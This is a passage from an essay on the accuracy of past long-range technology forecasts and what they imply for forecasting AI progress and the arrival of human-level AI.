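Tetlock and colleagues chose questions where 5% to 25% of cases would change over 25 years. Slow change helps long-range forecasters because today's facts remain useful. A country with no nuclear weapons programme is unlikely to test a bomb within five years, and still fairly unlikely to test one within ten. Most cases don't change, so a forecaster who can identify the few serious candidates for change will do well without knowing exactly when they will change.

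AI's abilities change too quickly to be forecast from their present values. A forecast of no change in FrontierMath scores, for example, would have been wrong almost at once. Some things AI may affect do change slowly, such as the number of practising radiologists, the share of adults who work, and the growth rate of a rich country's economy. Forecasts of these for 2035 can start from present values with some confidence. But people ask about them because AI might make them change much faster, and a long record of slow change can't show when that will happen.

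Fast change can be forecast well if it is steady. Computers improved very quickly after 1967, yet Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were most accurate on computing. Albright suggests this was because the trends towards more capable and cheaper computers were already visible. Someone who knew these trends could expect businesses to use computers widely, even without knowing what the machines would look like.

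Forecasts about computing did well during the same decades in which Herbert Simon's forecast of human-level AI by 1985 failed. That record is more encouraging for forecasts of computing power or the cost of running an AI model than for dates of human-level AI. Forecasters can use a trend to predict how much computing power will be available in a given year, but to predict when human-level AI could arrive, they must also know how much it requires. For AGI, they also have nothing like Tetlock's list of 21 possible nuclear powers. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so they can't work out from past cases how often such a thing happens.

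### Which way the errors ran

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to place events too early as too late, and Mullins found the same for forecasts of ten years or more. If people strongly tended to underestimate the long run, as in the second half of Amara's law, long-range forecasts should usually have placed events too late.

This balance probably makes the forecasters look less optimistic than they were, because timing errors can be measured only for events that eventually happened. If someone predicted human hibernation by 2000 and it never arrives, the forecast counts as a failure but adds nothing to the average timing error. The average therefore leaves out the most over-optimistic forecasts.

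Kahn and Wiener also expected too much of the innovations they considered very likely, more than half of which had not appeared after 33 years. At the longest horizons, Farmer and Lafond also forecast slightly more progress on costs than occurred. Tetlock and colleagues found errors in both directions. At 25 years, the average forecast was about six percentage points too high for nuclear weapons and three points too low for borders.

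However, a list of expected inventions can't reveal the technologies that forecasters failed to foresee, which are an important kind of underestimate. If forecasters in 1967 had missed a technology that later transformed the world, the omission wouldn't have made any of their 100 predictions wrong. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this gap in their own study, and consider failing to foresee a technology as serious a mistake as predicting one that never appears. The studies by Fye and colleagues and by Mullins have the same gap because they also began with written forecasts.

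Amara's law is also about the effects of technology, while most of these forecasts are about whether or when a technology will arrive. A person could correctly predict that every business would use computers and still badly underestimate how much this would change people's work. Mullins's set of 91 forecasts about the economy comes closest to covering effects. About 19% of them succeeded, the lowest rate for any subject. This shows that long-range economic effects are hard to predict, but a success rate alone can't show whether forecasters expected too much or too little.
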